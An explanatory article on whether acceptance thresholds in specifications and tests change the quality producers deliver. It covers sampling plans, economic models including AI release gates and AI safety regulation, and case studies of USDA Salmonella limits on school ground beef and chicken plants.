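# Do acceptance thresholds in specifications and evaluations change what producers deliver?

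## What is an acceptance threshold, and what could it change?

An acceptance threshold is the measured value at which a product passes a test. Armies set thresholds for helmets and ammunition, regulators for children's clothing, and AI developers for models they are about to release. The statistical theory goes back to the 1920s, when Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of the Bell telephone system worked out how many items an inspector has to test to judge a whole delivery. They completed a set of inspection tables for the US Army in 1942, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*. A threshold may raise quality, as the people who set it usually hope. It may also just sort good products from bad ones, or change nothing except test scores.

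For example, when the US Army buys combat helmets, the manufacturer first submits sample helmets for a test of the design. If the design passes, production starts, and helmets from each lot (a production batch) must pass a further test before the Army accepts that lot. In the main test, testers fire 9-mm bullets at fixed points on the shell. Under the Army's original rule, a design met the penetration requirement if none of 20 shots went through (National Research Council, *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets*, 2014).

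A specification is the written statement of the properties a product must have, such as a helmet's weight and resistance to bullets. The acceptance threshold for the helmet is zero penetrations. A gate is a point where a product may not go forward unless it meets a threshold, such as the decision to buy or refuse the helmet. An AI developer that holds back a model until it passes certain tests has a release gate. The producer is whoever makes the product and chooses how much to spend on its quality, such as a helmet firm, a meat plant or an AI developer. Delivered quality is how the product performs for the people who receive it, rather than how it does in tests. A helmet's delivered quality is whether it stops what hits a soldier's head.

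### How a buyer judges a batch from a sample

Testing often destroys the product. *Considerations in the Use of Sampling Plans for Effecting Compliance* (Broussalian, Farrar and colleagues, 1975) gives the example of the American flammability standard for children's sleepwear, which set a limit of 17.8 cm on the average length of char after a tester ignites the fabric in a set way. Testing every pair of pyjamas would leave none to sell, so the tester burns a few and draws a conclusion about the rest.

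A sampling plan is the rule for drawing that conclusion: test *n* items from the batch, and accept the batch if at most *c* of them are defective. Take a plan with *n* = 50 and *c* = 1. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is defective and the tester picks items at random, the buyer accepts the batch with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = (1-p)^{50} + 50\,p\,(1-p)^{49}$$

where the two terms are the chances of finding no defective item and exactly one. Some values:

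| True share of defective items | Chance that the buyer accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

A plot of these chances against the true defect rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal plan would accept every batch up to some defect rate and reject every batch above it, so its curve would drop vertically. A real curve slopes, so two kinds of mistake are possible. Producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a batch that was good enough, and consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts one that was not. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, gives 5% and 10% as the usual targets for the two risks. If the buyer inspects 50 items and allows one defect, a producer has to get down to about 0.7% defective to face only a 5% risk of rejection, while the buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch drops to 10%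 only when about 7.6% of the batch is defective. Between those rates, acceptance depends heavily on which items happen to be sampled.

Bad batches therefore sometimes pass a sampling procedure and good ones sometimes fail, which is why Broussalian and colleagues call it an error to define a conforming batch as one that passes. A product can also meet a threshold of zero failures and still have defects. The National Research Council calculates that a helmet shell that lets through 3% of bullets will stop 20 shots in a row 54% of the time.

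### Screening and incentive

In *The Economic Incentive Provided by Sampling Inspection* (1960), the statistician I. D. Hill drew the basic distinction in this discussion, between the curative and incentive aspects of inspection. Hill also sketched how a theory of sampling might take the incentive into account.

Cure means dealing with bad products that already exist. The screening effect is the change in delivered quality that comes from rejecting bad products or producers. Suppose half of a buyer's batches are 1% defective and half are 5% defective. Without inspection, 3% of the items the buyer receives are defective. Under the 50-item plan, the buyer accepts 91% of the better batches and 28% of the worse ones, so the average defect rate among accepted batches falls to about 1.9%, even though no producer has done anything differently.

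However, screening improves the quality of what the buyer accepts only if some batches are better than others. If every batch comes from the same steady process and 3% of items are defective, the buyer rejects 44% of the batches, but those that pass are no better than those that fail, because only chance decided which samples held two or more defective items. A buyer who knows the plan but not how much the batches vary therefore cannot work out the quality of the batches that pass.

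The incentive effect is the change in delivered quality that occurs because the threshold leads producers to make better products. Under the same plan, a producer sells 28% of its batches if they are 5% defective and 91% if they are 1% defective. How much the producer reduces defects depends on what better quality costs.

Designers of sampling schemes have long counted on this. The stated purpose of the international standard for inspecting a series of lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), is to induce suppliers to keep up their average quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots. Under the current edition (2026), inspectors switch to tightened inspection when quality deteriorates, and the authority in charge can reward consistently good quality with smaller samples or skipped lots. But Broussalian and colleagues, who looked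 at the military schemes from which such standards descend, wrote in 1975 that exactly how well the incentives work "is not really known", and they could point to few evaluations.

One limit can produce both effects at once. In an appendix to the same study, Ian Bartky imagines five manufacturers, A to E, in descending order of safety. A fairly loose limit drives E out of the market and makes D raise the safety of its products to C's level. A tighter limit gives C a reason to control its process more closely, so that fewer of its items fail to meet it. Shoppers would get safer products on average, but they could not tell from the average how much of the gain came from E's departure and how much from improvements at C and D.

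### Deming's objection

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers after the Second World War, wrote in *Out of the Crisis* that "Inspection to improve quality is too late, ineffective, costly," in a passage that the Deming Institute reproduces. An item's quality is already set by the time an inspector sees it. Hunter notes in *Inspection is too late* that Deming credited Dodge, who drew up the sampling tables, with the thought that "You can not inspect quality into a product." Deming's remedy, the third point in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, was to build quality in from the start, which removes the need for mass inspection.

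Deming is right that inspection cannot improve an item already made. Screening can only keep it from a customer. But Hill's incentive aspect still applies, because the producer knows about the inspection before making the batch, and the prospect of losing the batch can change which materials the producer buys and how closely it controls the process. Starbird (1994), in *The Effect of Acceptance Sampling and Risk Aversion on the Quality Delivered*, used a numerical model of a risk-averse supplier and concluded that, because the risk of rejection motivates the supplier to improve, a buyer can have an economic reason to sample even without a statistical one. For example, sampling does not separate better batches from worse ones when the process is steady at 3% defective, but a producer who loses 44% of its batches has a strong reason to fix the process. Wan, Xu and Ni (2013), in *The incentive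 effect of acceptance sampling plans in a supply chain*, likewise treat inspection as both a screen and an incentive when a buyer pays only for batches that pass.

These are models, and they assume a producer who knows how to improve. Where that assumption fails, Deming's objection still has some force. He estimated that about 94% of problems, and of the chances to fix them, belong to the system that management runs. A threshold on a firm's whole output at least makes the people in charge of that system bear the consequences of failure. But a rejected batch often gives them little information about what is wrong.

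### When only the test result changes

A threshold can also change test results without changing the product. The compliance gap is the difference between how a passed test suggests the product performs and how it performs in use.

The gap can open up without fraud. If a producer whose batches are 5% defective can resubmit a rejected batch, unaltered, for a fresh sample, allowing up to three attempts raises the batch's chance of acceptance from 28% to 63%. The gap can also come from the choice of test. The main helmet test uses 9-mm bullets, but according to the National Research Council, explosive weapons, including the fragments they throw out, have caused most injuries in every major conflict since the Second World War. The council's committee also found no scientific basis for linking the test measurements to brain injury. A manufacturer could therefore improve its results against bullets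 without making soldiers any safer from fragments.

### Telling the three apart

A little algebra separates screening from incentive. Let producer *i* supply a share $s_i$ of everything buyers receive, with a true defect rate $d_i$, and assume for simplicity that each producer's batches are all alike. The average defect rate that buyers face is $D = \sum s_i d_i$. With primes for the values after the threshold comes in,

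$$D' - D = \sum s_i'\,(d_i' - d_i) \;+\; \sum (s_i' - s_i)\,d_i$$

The sum with $(d_i' - d_i)$ measures the effect of producers changing their quality, and the sum with $(s_i' - s_i)$ measures the effect of a change in who supplies the market. Suppose three producers with equal shares have defect rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. After the threshold is introduced, the worst one leaves, the middle one improves to 2%, and the remaining two split the market equally. The average defect rate falls from 4% to 1.5%. The exit accounts for 2 percentage points of that 2.5-point drop, and better production for only 0.5.

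To fill in the formula, a researcher has to observe the same producer with and without the threshold. It also helps to compare similar producers who never faced the threshold, since quality may have been rising anyway. Producers may still have reasons to deliver good quality without a threshold. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) contrast an American purchasing system, in which buyers inspect deliveries and threaten to reject them, with a Japanese one, in which an implicit promise of renewed contracts motivates suppliers. Removing a threshold might make little difference to a supplier in the Japanese system.

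The researcher also needs to know how many producers left, how many batches buyers rejected, and roughly where those batches went. If a producer sells its rejected batches in another country, one group of buyers gains at the expense of another.

Finally, the defect rates have to come from a measure of quality independent of the gate, such as injuries, failures in the field, or tests the producer could not prepare for. If the gate's own scores are used as $d_i$, producers who have only learned to pass will appear to have improved.

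A high pass rate doesn't show that a threshold changed what producers deliver. When 91% of batches pass the 50-item plan, producers may have cut their defects to 1%, or they may have been at 1% before anyone set a limit. The worst producers may have stopped supplying, or someone may be picking samples that are likely to pass. The limit may also be too loose to constrain anyone, which was the National Research Council's concern about military helmets. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office replaced the Army's 20-shot rule with a 240-shot test that allowed up to 17 penetrations. The larger test gave more precise estimates, and a design that lets through 10% of bullets has roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing under either rule. But manufacturers were already doing far better than that, with 7 penetrations in 12,147 test shots. To have a 90% chance of passing the old test, a manufacturer had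 to keep penetrations to about 0.5%. Under the new test, it could let them rise to 5% and still pass 95% of the time. The council's committee warned that manufacturers might lose their incentive to keep helmets as resistant as they were. If penetrations did rise to 5%, a buyer who watched only the pass rate would see it fall from nearly 100% to 95%.

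## When should a threshold make a producer do better?

A helmet maker facing a looser test has to weigh what it would save by making weaker shells against the sales it would lose. Economists write this as a choice of defect rate. A producer sells batches to a buyer who tests a sample from each one, and it picks the defect rate *p* that gives the highest expected profit per batch,

$$\Pi(p) = V\,A(p) - C(p)$$

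where *V* is the price of an accepted batch, *A*(*p*) is the chance that the buyer accepts it (the operating characteristic curve), and *C*(*p*) is the cost of making it. Fewer defects cost more. The producer pays *C* either way, and a rejected batch earns nothing.

If the buyer accepted everything, *A* would equal 1 at every defect rate and the producer would make the cheapest, worst batch it could. Real producers have other reasons to care about quality, such as reputation, but leaving them out makes the threshold's effect easier to see.

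At the most profitable defect rate, a slightly worse batch would save exactly as much cost as it would lose in expected revenue:

$$V\,A'(p) = C'(p)$$

The left side is the price times the slope of the acceptance curve, so the incentive to improve is strongest where the curve is steepest.

### A worked example

For the plan that tests 50 items and allows one defect, the slope is

$$A'(p) = -2450\,p\,(1-p)^{48}$$

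which is steepest at *p* = 1/49, or about 2.04% defective. There, cutting the defect rate by a tenth of a percentage point raises the chance of acceptance by almost 1.9 points. The same cut adds less than half a point for a producer at 0.2%, who passes nearly every time anyway, and less than 0.2 points for one at 10%, who nearly always fails. A bad producer might still gain from a large improvement, since going from 10% to 2% raises its chance of acceptance from 3% to 74%, but small steps earn it almost nothing.

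Now let *V* = 100 and *C* = *k*/*p*, with *p* as a fraction, so that halving the defect rate doubles the cost. A producer with a low *k* is good at avoiding defects. The first-order condition becomes

$$245{,}000\,p^3(1-p)^{48} = k$$

and where it has two solutions, the smaller one is the profitable one. The producer also has to check that its profit there is above zero, because otherwise it does better by not supplying at all. Solving the same problem for a stricter plan, with 50 items and no defects allowed, gives the last column.

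| Cost factor *k* | One defect allowed | No defects allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7% defective, 80% accepted, profit 50 | 1.4% defective, 49% accepted, profit 14 |
| 1.2 | 2.6% defective, 63% accepted, profit 16 | stays out |
| 2 | stays out | stays out |

With one defect allowed, the producer with *k* = 2 would do best at about 3.7% defective but still lose about 10 per batch. Any producer with *k* above about 1.67 stays out under this plan. With no defects allowed, the cutoff drops to about 0.73.

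The two slopes are equal at exactly 2% defective. Below that rate the zero-defect plan gives the stronger incentive to improve, and above it the one-defect plan does. Under the stricter plan, the better producer, at 1.7%, therefore improves, while the one at 2.6% has a weaker incentive and a much lower chance of a sale, and leaves.

Suppose the two active producers make equal numbers of batches. When the buyer tightens the plan, the average defect rate in accepted batches falls from about 2.1% to 1.4%. About 0.4 points of that fall come from the weaker producer's exit and about 0.2 from the better one's improvement, by the formula that separates screening from incentive. The buyer also accepts only about a third as many batches as before.

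### What it costs to fail

A rejected batch is rarely worthless. If the producer can sell it elsewhere for *W*, the producer's expected revenue is *W* + (*V* − *W*)*A*(*p*), so only the price gap, *V* − *W*, gives it a reason to improve. With *W* = 60, the producer with *k* = 0.5 lets its defect rate rise from 1.7% to about 2.6%.

The buyer can widen the gap with a penalty for rejected batches or a bonus for accepted ones. Starbird (2001), in *Penalties, rewards, and inspection*, showed that under sampling inspection either can replace the other as a way to motivate a supplier, and that the amount needed depends on how the buyer inspects. In the worked example, a penalty of 50 or a bonus of 50 makes the producer with *k* = 1.2 cut its defects from 2.6% to 2.1%. But the bonus leaves the producer a profit of about 50 per batch, while the penalty leaves it 0.4, so a slightly larger penalty would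 drive it out of the market.

Starbird concluded from his 1994 model that risk-averse suppliers deliver higher quality. This holds only partly in the example. With a *k* of 0.5, a producer who would accept a certain 38 in place of a coin flip for 100 or nothing delivers 1.5% defective instead of 1.7%, because spending on quality works like insurance against rejection. With a *k* of 1.2, the defect rate falls only from 2.6% to 2.5%, and the producer comes close to quitting. For producers who fail about half the time, spending more on quality increases what they lose if they are rejected, so risk aversion makes them spend less.

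Starbird also found that more capable suppliers do not necessarily deliver higher quality. They always do in the worked example, because a lower *k* means fewer defects, but this is partly a result of the cost function used there.

A threshold can make a producer aim for zero defects only if perfection has a finite cost, which rules out *C* = *k*/*p*. Even then, the incentive depends on the sampling plan. The acceptance curve is steepest at *p* = 0 when the buyer allows no defects, but it is flat there when the buyer allows one, so in that case removing the last few defects wins almost no extra sales. Starbird (1997), in *Acceptance sampling, imperfect production, and the optimality of zero defects*, added a fixed charge to the supplier for every defective item that reaches the buyer, and derived conditions under which zero defects is the cheapest policy. Such a charge gives the supplier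 a reason to remove the last defects even if the sampling plan allows them.

A buyer can vary the price with observed quality instead of paying all or nothing. *Pricing Policies Contingent on Observed Product Quality* (Durbin, 1965) describes a buyer who chooses a sample size and a price schedule, while the producer chooses the true quality at a known cost. If the price falls by a fixed amount for each defect found, a producer at 8% defective gains as much from removing a percentage point of defects as one at 2%, so the expected payment has no flat ends like those of the acceptance curve.

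All this assumes the producer believes the buyer will inspect. Testing costs money, and a buyer who expects good batches would like to skip it. A supplier who foresees that has less reason to make the batches good. Wan and colleagues compared a game in which buyer and supplier choose at the same time with one in which one side commits first. In their numerical experiments, both the sampling plan and the supplier's effort changed with the order of play and with how the two firms split the losses from a recall.

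### Leaving the bar vague

Buyers sometimes withhold the exact threshold. *Specification Vagueness and Supply Quality Risk* (Wang, 2013) cites Honda, which might not tell a supplier exactly how much drag a hinge should have at the start of a new product line. A Honda manager said the vagueness helped push quality up.

In Wang's model, a supplier owes the buyer a fixed number of units but can't fully control their quality. It can make spare units and deliver only the best. The buyer accepts units above some minimum quality, which the supplier either knows or has to guess. Wang proves that some uncertainty about the minimum can lead the supplier to make more spare units, which raises the average quality of what it delivers. Too much uncertainty has the opposite effect. The less reliable the supplier's process is, the more attractive a vague specification becomes compared with an exact one.

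The supplier in this model sorts its hinges before the buyer sees them, but doesn't get any better at making them. The remaining units presumably go to scrap or to somebody else. Wang studies this response because improving the process can be very costly where technology limits it, and because some products can't be reworked. The buyer still gets better units at the same price, but a researcher who sees delivered quality rise after a change in specification may not be able to tell whether the production line has improved.

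### Producers of unequal ability

Suppose a certifier measures quality exactly, instead of from a noisy sample as before, and publishes only whether a product passed. A producer then gains nothing by exceeding the standard. Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, analyzes a market where producers differ in ability, the certifier cannot pay them, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect given the rating. Under pass/fail, the least able producers choose zero quality, and everyone else exactly meets the standard.

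In one of Xiao's cost functions, a producer of ability θ pays *q*²/(2θ) to reach quality *q*. If buyers see quality exactly, the producer's profit is *q* − *q*²/(2θ), which is highest at *q* = θ. Under a pass/fail standard *q*₀, passing earns *q*₀ and costs *q*₀²/(2θ), so it is worthwhile for anyone whose ability is at least half the standard. A pass/fail test can therefore get up to twice as much quality out of a producer as full disclosure would. But producers whose ability is less than half the standard, who would have delivered something under full disclosure, now deliver nothing.

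Which effect wins depends on how many producers are on each side. The table gives the results for abilities between 0 and 1.

| Spread of ability | Average quality, full disclosure | Best pass/fail standard | Share who give up | Average quality, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Mostly high (density 2θ) | 0.67 | 1.15 | 33% | 0.77 |
| Mostly low (density 2(1−θ)) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 56% | 0.30 |

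These averages count a producer who gives up as delivering zero. A buyer who looks only at the products on sale sees quality equal to the standard, which in all three cases is about 1.7 to 2 times the average under full disclosure. An evaluation that covers only certified products will therefore make pass/fail look better than it is for the market as a whole.

Xiao's general results follow the same pattern. If producers become more common as ability rises, across the whole range, a pass/fail test gives the highest average quality of any rating scheme. If ability is concentrated around one middle value, as in most familiar bell-shaped distributions, the best scheme hides everything below a minimum standard and reveals exact quality above it, so the most able producers still have a reason to exceed the minimum. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal quality certification*, had already shown this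 for schemes that involve no chance. By Xiao's account, Zapechelnyuk also found that a pass/fail test does equally well when producers are similar enough. With the cost function above, "similar enough" means the weakest producer has at least half the ability of the strongest.

Randomness helps only when there are few middling producers compared with both weak and strong ones. A certifier could then give a seal to every product that meets the standard, and publish the full score for some of them at random. A weak producer has more reason to reach the standard, because buyers may take its product for an average one. A strong producer invests more if a higher score is more likely to be published. Producers in the middle lose some of their incentive, but this matters little if there are few of them. Randomness raises average quality by 0.37% in one of Xiao's examples and by more than 10.69% in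 another, where about two-thirds of producers are clustered at the very bottom and the rest are spread evenly above them.

Xiao suggests that results like these may help to explain why pass/fail tests are so common. Two other papers offer explanations that don't depend on the tests' effect on quality. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to disclose, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model in *Coarse Grades*, pass/fail grades can inform the public better than exact scores because more producers are willing to take the test.

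Regulators could also reward producers for going beyond the standard. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers submit their models to a regulator, who rejects any model below a safety threshold and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair earns a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. With a threshold alone, developers in this setting have no reason to spend more than it takes to pass. With the premium, they exceed the threshold in equilibrium, and in the paper's experiments compliance rose by 20% over a minimum standard alone. The regulator must be able to rank the models that pass, which requires a finer measurement than pass/fail.

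### Where to set the bar

Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, studies a platform that tests new creators' work on a limited audience and promotes it if enough viewers respond. Creators choose how much to invest before they enter. As in the sampling example, their incentive to invest depends on how steeply the probability of passing rises with the success rate per trial. With *n* trials and *s* required successes, it rises most steeply at a success rate of (*s* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Extra effort hardly changes the odds when almost everyone passes or almost everyone fails, so Nguyen advises setting the bar where roughly 30–70% of entrants pass. Raising a bar that most entrants already fail can reduce the quality they choose.

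The range is a rule of thumb that doesn't hold for every test. Under the 50-item plan with one defect allowed, the pass rate rises most steeply with the share of sound items at the point where 73% of batches pass. Under a plan that allows no defects, it rises most steeply when every item is sound and every batch passes. In Nguyen's formula, the slope of the pass rate divided by the pass rate itself keeps rising as passing gets rarer, so a large, rare prize is the cheaper way to create a given incentive, at least for creators who don't mind risk. This contradicts Nguyen's argument that a bonus for passing buys the most effort per expected dollar in the middle range.

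A pass rate in the middle can also help a buyer choose between products whose quality is already fixed, but setting a different threshold for each product works better. In *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021) consider a buyer who wants the better of two products and learns only whether each one passes. If both products face the same test, the best threshold is one that half of products pass, and the buyer picks the worse product a quarter of the time. The error rate falls to a sixth if one product faces a test that a third of products would pass and the other faces a test that two-thirds would pass, though a producer might reasonably object to facing a harder test than its rival.

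Regulators often start from how bad mistakes would be instead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a release threshold for AI models from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of one in 100, and 92,097 to rule out one in 10,000. This calculation treats the model as fixed. A regulator who also wants to change how developers build models has to consider how extra safety work affects their chance of passing, and the two aims may require different thresholds.

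How much buyers care about quality also matters. *Raising the Bar* (2023), a study of seller certification on eBay, found that stricter requirements mainly benefited consumers in markets with more complaints, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Hui, one of the researchers, suggested that a ride-hailing platform might do better to lower its requirements, since passengers mostly just need an adequate driver.

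Camboni and Carnehl find that when a certifier can see both what producers invest and what they make, the best pass/fail test offers two ways to pass. A producer can either reach a high bar on output, or reach a lower one and show enough investment. Testing investment alone rewards effort directly but guarantees nothing about the product.

### When two firms make the product

Thresholds are harder to set when one company builds on another's work, as when a hospital supplier adapts a general AI model for medical use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which builds the base technology, and a specialist, which adapts it. The regulator announces minimum safety levels and enforces them perfectly. The firms agree how to split the revenue, the generalist raises safety to some level, and the specialist may then add to it.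 Revenue rises in proportion to final safety, each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and either firm can refuse to take part.

In the paper's simplest numerical case, every cost and revenue coefficient equals 1. If the firms split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns about 0.19. If the regulator then requires 0.49 from the specialist only, final safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that threshold. The generalist can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.005, and the generalist's profit rises to 0.245.

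Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share, some floor below the unregulated level backfires in this way. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and a floor of 0.38 cuts final safety by about a quarter, a larger loss than in their example. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, because the generalist then earns more by investing as before. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

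Floors on both firms can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without floors, both firms invest too little because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the extra revenue. Binding floors can fix this, but a promise between the firms would not, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the generalist had invested.

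The backfiring result depends on how the model is built. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider serving several competing firms, and finds that minimum safety levels on either the provider or the firms raise investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simple quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Tsoy's provider also invests before it negotiates its fees, so safer work can earn it a better deal, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split first. Strict floors still reduce profits in Tsoy's model and may drive the provider out of the market. The model covers common, lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophic risks.

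Neither paper tests its model against real firms. The backfiring result is best read as a warning about one design, a weak floor on the last firm in the chain, rather than a prediction about AI regulation in general.

### A producer who can alter the measurement

These models mostly let a producer raise its chance of passing only by making or delivering something better. Nguyen explicitly assumes that the platform measures outcomes and that creators cannot manipulate them. Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator evaluate models on data from the same distribution, so a developer's model cannot do well on the test and badly elsewhere.

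In the worked example, suppose the producer can influence which items the buyer tests, so that the sample is only half as defective as the batch. The chance of acceptance becomes *A*(*p*/2). The producer with *k* = 0.5 lets its defect rate rise from 1.7% to about 2.5%, yet its acceptance rate goes up from 80% to 87%. Its profit rises by about 17 per batch, which is the most it would pay to influence the sample. The producer with *k* = 2, which stayed out of the market under honest sampling, now enters with batches that are 4.7% defective. The buyer loses part of both the incentive effect and the screening effect, while seeing a higher pass rate from its existing supplier.

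More generally, if a producer can spend money on either quality or the measurement, it will divide its budget so that the last pound spent on each raises the chance of passing by the same amount. Raising the cost of failure makes both kinds of spending more attractive. Whether delivered quality improves depends on which is cheaper, and we can't work that out from the formulas above without evidence about the particular test.

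The models also generally treat quality as a single number. In practice, a threshold on one property, such as a helmet's resistance to bullets, can give the producer a reason to spend less on the others.

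## Did stricter Salmonella limits make meat cleaner?

American meat comes closer than most products to a direct test of these models. Since 1998, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has tested raw meat for Salmonella, a group of bacteria that can cause food poisoning. It has changed its limits several times, and some plants make the same product for buyers with very different limits.

### Ground beef for school lunches

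Two USDA agencies set limits for Salmonella in ground beef. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) oversees meat for the general market and allows up to 5 positive results in 53 samples, or 9.4%. The Agricultural Marketing Service buys about half of the ground beef served in the National School Lunch Program, and since 2003 it has refused any 10,000-pound lot that tests positive. The supplier has to sell a refused lot for a less valuable use, such as cooked meat, or throw it away. A supplier that keeps failing can lose its approval.

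Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay (2014), in *The Food Safety Performance of Ground Beef Suppliers*, compared test results from 2006 to 2012. Some plants had approval to supply schools and bid for contracts in a given year. Others had approval but did not bid, and most sold only to commercial buyers. Amber Waves' *Strict Standards Nearly Eliminate Salmonella From Ground Beef Supplied to Schools* gives the share of samples that tested positive in each group:

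| Beef | Observations | Positive samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to schools by plants that bid | 151 | 0.7% |
| Sold commercially by plants that bid | 60 | 1.6% |
| Sold by commercial-only plants | 1,597 | 1.9% |
| Sold commercially by approved plants that did not bid | 51 | 4.1% |

Every group was well inside the FSIS limit, so that limit can't explain the differences between them.

Much of the screening took place before any lots were tested for the schools, because weaker plants chose not to bid. Ollinger and Bovay (2018), in *Pass or Fail*, studied plants' decisions first to register as suppliers and then to bid, and found that the plants that bid were relatively productive and had strong Salmonella results. In the 2014 data, 85% of bidding plants had positives below half the FSIS limit when last tested, compared with 56% of approved plants that did not bid. This resembles the model in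 which high-cost producers leave the market when the buyer tightens the plan.

Plants' ability to stay out mattered because the cleanest ones were less likely to seek approval. The purchasing agency must accept the lowest bid, which favours plants that spend little, and approval is fairly cheap to get. Only 39% of approved plants had Salmonella-positive rates at or below a tenth of the FSIS limit, compared with 59% of plants that sold only to commercial buyers.

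If every approved plant had supplied schools with its ordinary commercial beef, in proportion to the number of observations, about 2.7% of samples would have tested positive for Salmonella. With only the plants that bid, the figure would have been 1.6%. In the beef that bidders actually sent to schools, it was 0.7%. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the 2-percentage-point improvement comes from which plants bid, and the rest from what those plants did differently for schools.

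Sorting may explain some of the second part, which looks like an incentive effect. A plant could test its own lots and send only the clean ones to schools. To get from 1.6% to 0.7%, it would need to catch a little over half of its contaminated lots and sell them to somebody else. As Ollinger and colleagues point out, this changes who eats the contaminated beef without making the total supply safer. The purchasing agency began to forbid this prescreening in April 2014, after the study period. During the study, the agency tested only one of the five bins in each lot.

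Besides meeting the Salmonella limit, plants supplying schools had to remove major lymph glands, a likely source of Salmonella, and use at least two processing steps that control bacteria. These requirements could have made the beef cleaner even without testing. The school and commercial results are also not perfectly comparable, because they cover different plant-years, and plant operators took the school samples while FSIS ran the commercial tests.

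If plants had cleaned up their whole operation to win school contracts, their commercial beef should have improved too. But after Ollinger and colleagues allowed for plant size, age and other characteristics, that beef was no better than beef from commercial-only plants. This doesn't rule out a wider improvement, because the low-cost plants that seek approval may have had worse beef to begin with.

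*Pass or Fail* calls the incentives from the zero-tolerance standard "highly effective" and reports that school beef was 21–22 percentage points more likely to meet such a standard than beef in ordinary inspections. Schools clearly got cleaner beef, but it is much less certain how much cleaner the standard made American ground beef as a whole.

### A limit that chicken plants could fail

FSIS set its first Salmonella limits in 1996. In chicken plants, inspectors took one carcass a day from the line for 51 operating days, and the plant met the standard if no more than 12 tested positive. FSIS chose that limit so that a plant at the industry's baseline level would pass 80% of the time (Ollinger and Bovay 2020, *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*). That implies about 20% of carcasses carried Salmonella at baseline.

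Unlike the school-beef limit, this threshold did not stop a plant that failed from selling its chicken. Three failures in a row brought tougher oversight, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS could not shut a plant down by withdrawing its inspectors over poor Salmonella results. In terms of the earlier model, failing cost a plant little because it got nearly the same price either way.

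The limit was also loose. A plant where 10% of carcasses were contaminated would pass 99.9% of the time, so it had almost nothing to gain by improving. And because FSIS tied the limit to the industry's past performance, it could tighten the limit only if the industry got cleaner, which gave plants that preferred an easy standard a reason not to improve.

Illness from chicken fell at first, by an estimated 190,000 cases a year between 1996 and 2000, but the 1996 rule also required new hygiene plans, which may explain some of the drop. The improvement in chicken test results didn't last. The share of chicken carcasses testing positive for Salmonella rose from less than 10% in 2000 to about 14% in 2005, while positives in ground beef, hogs and cattle fell by half or more.

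### Publishing the names

In 2006 FSIS replaced pass and fail with three categories, and warned that it would favour publishing plants' results unless 90% of plants reached the best category. In March 2008 it began posting the names of plants in the two lower categories. The table is based on *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (Bovay, 2024), which covers carcass tests at all federally inspected chicken plants.

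| Period | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Names published | Positive samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1999 – May 2006 | Pass: 0–12 | – | Fail: 13 or more | None | 12.9% |
| May 2006 – Mar 2008 | 0–6 | 7–12 | 13 or more | None | 10.0% |
| Mar 2008 – Jun 2011 | 0–6 | 7–12 | 13 or more | Categories 2 and 3 | 6.8% |
| Jul 2011 – May 2015 | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 or more | Category 3 only | 4.2% |

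Bovay estimates that publication in 2008 cut positive Salmonella tests by about 55%. Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 plants from 2000 to 2010 and found a drop of 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 announcement, then another 3 to 5 points after publication began. They compared each plant with itself over time, so the drop reflects plants responding to the incentive, at least in their test results, rather than bad plants closing.

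The larger fall came before FSIS had published any names. Ollinger and Bovay attribute it mainly to the threat of publication. FSIS also increased its oversight of poor performers in 2006, but it did the same for hog and ground-beef plants, where Salmonella did not fall in the same way. They call that comparison only suggestive, because the industries use different technologies and were already on different trends.

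The study had no real control group, because FSIS inspects all but the smallest chicken plants. Its estimates also depend on a model in which the share of positive tests would have risen by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points a year without the policy changes, so the estimated effect is larger than the actual fall from about 14% to 5%. Customers were also demanding cleaner chicken over the same period. Still, the share of positive tests had been rising for five years and then fell sharply in an industry that FSIS had singled out, so the threat probably had some effect.

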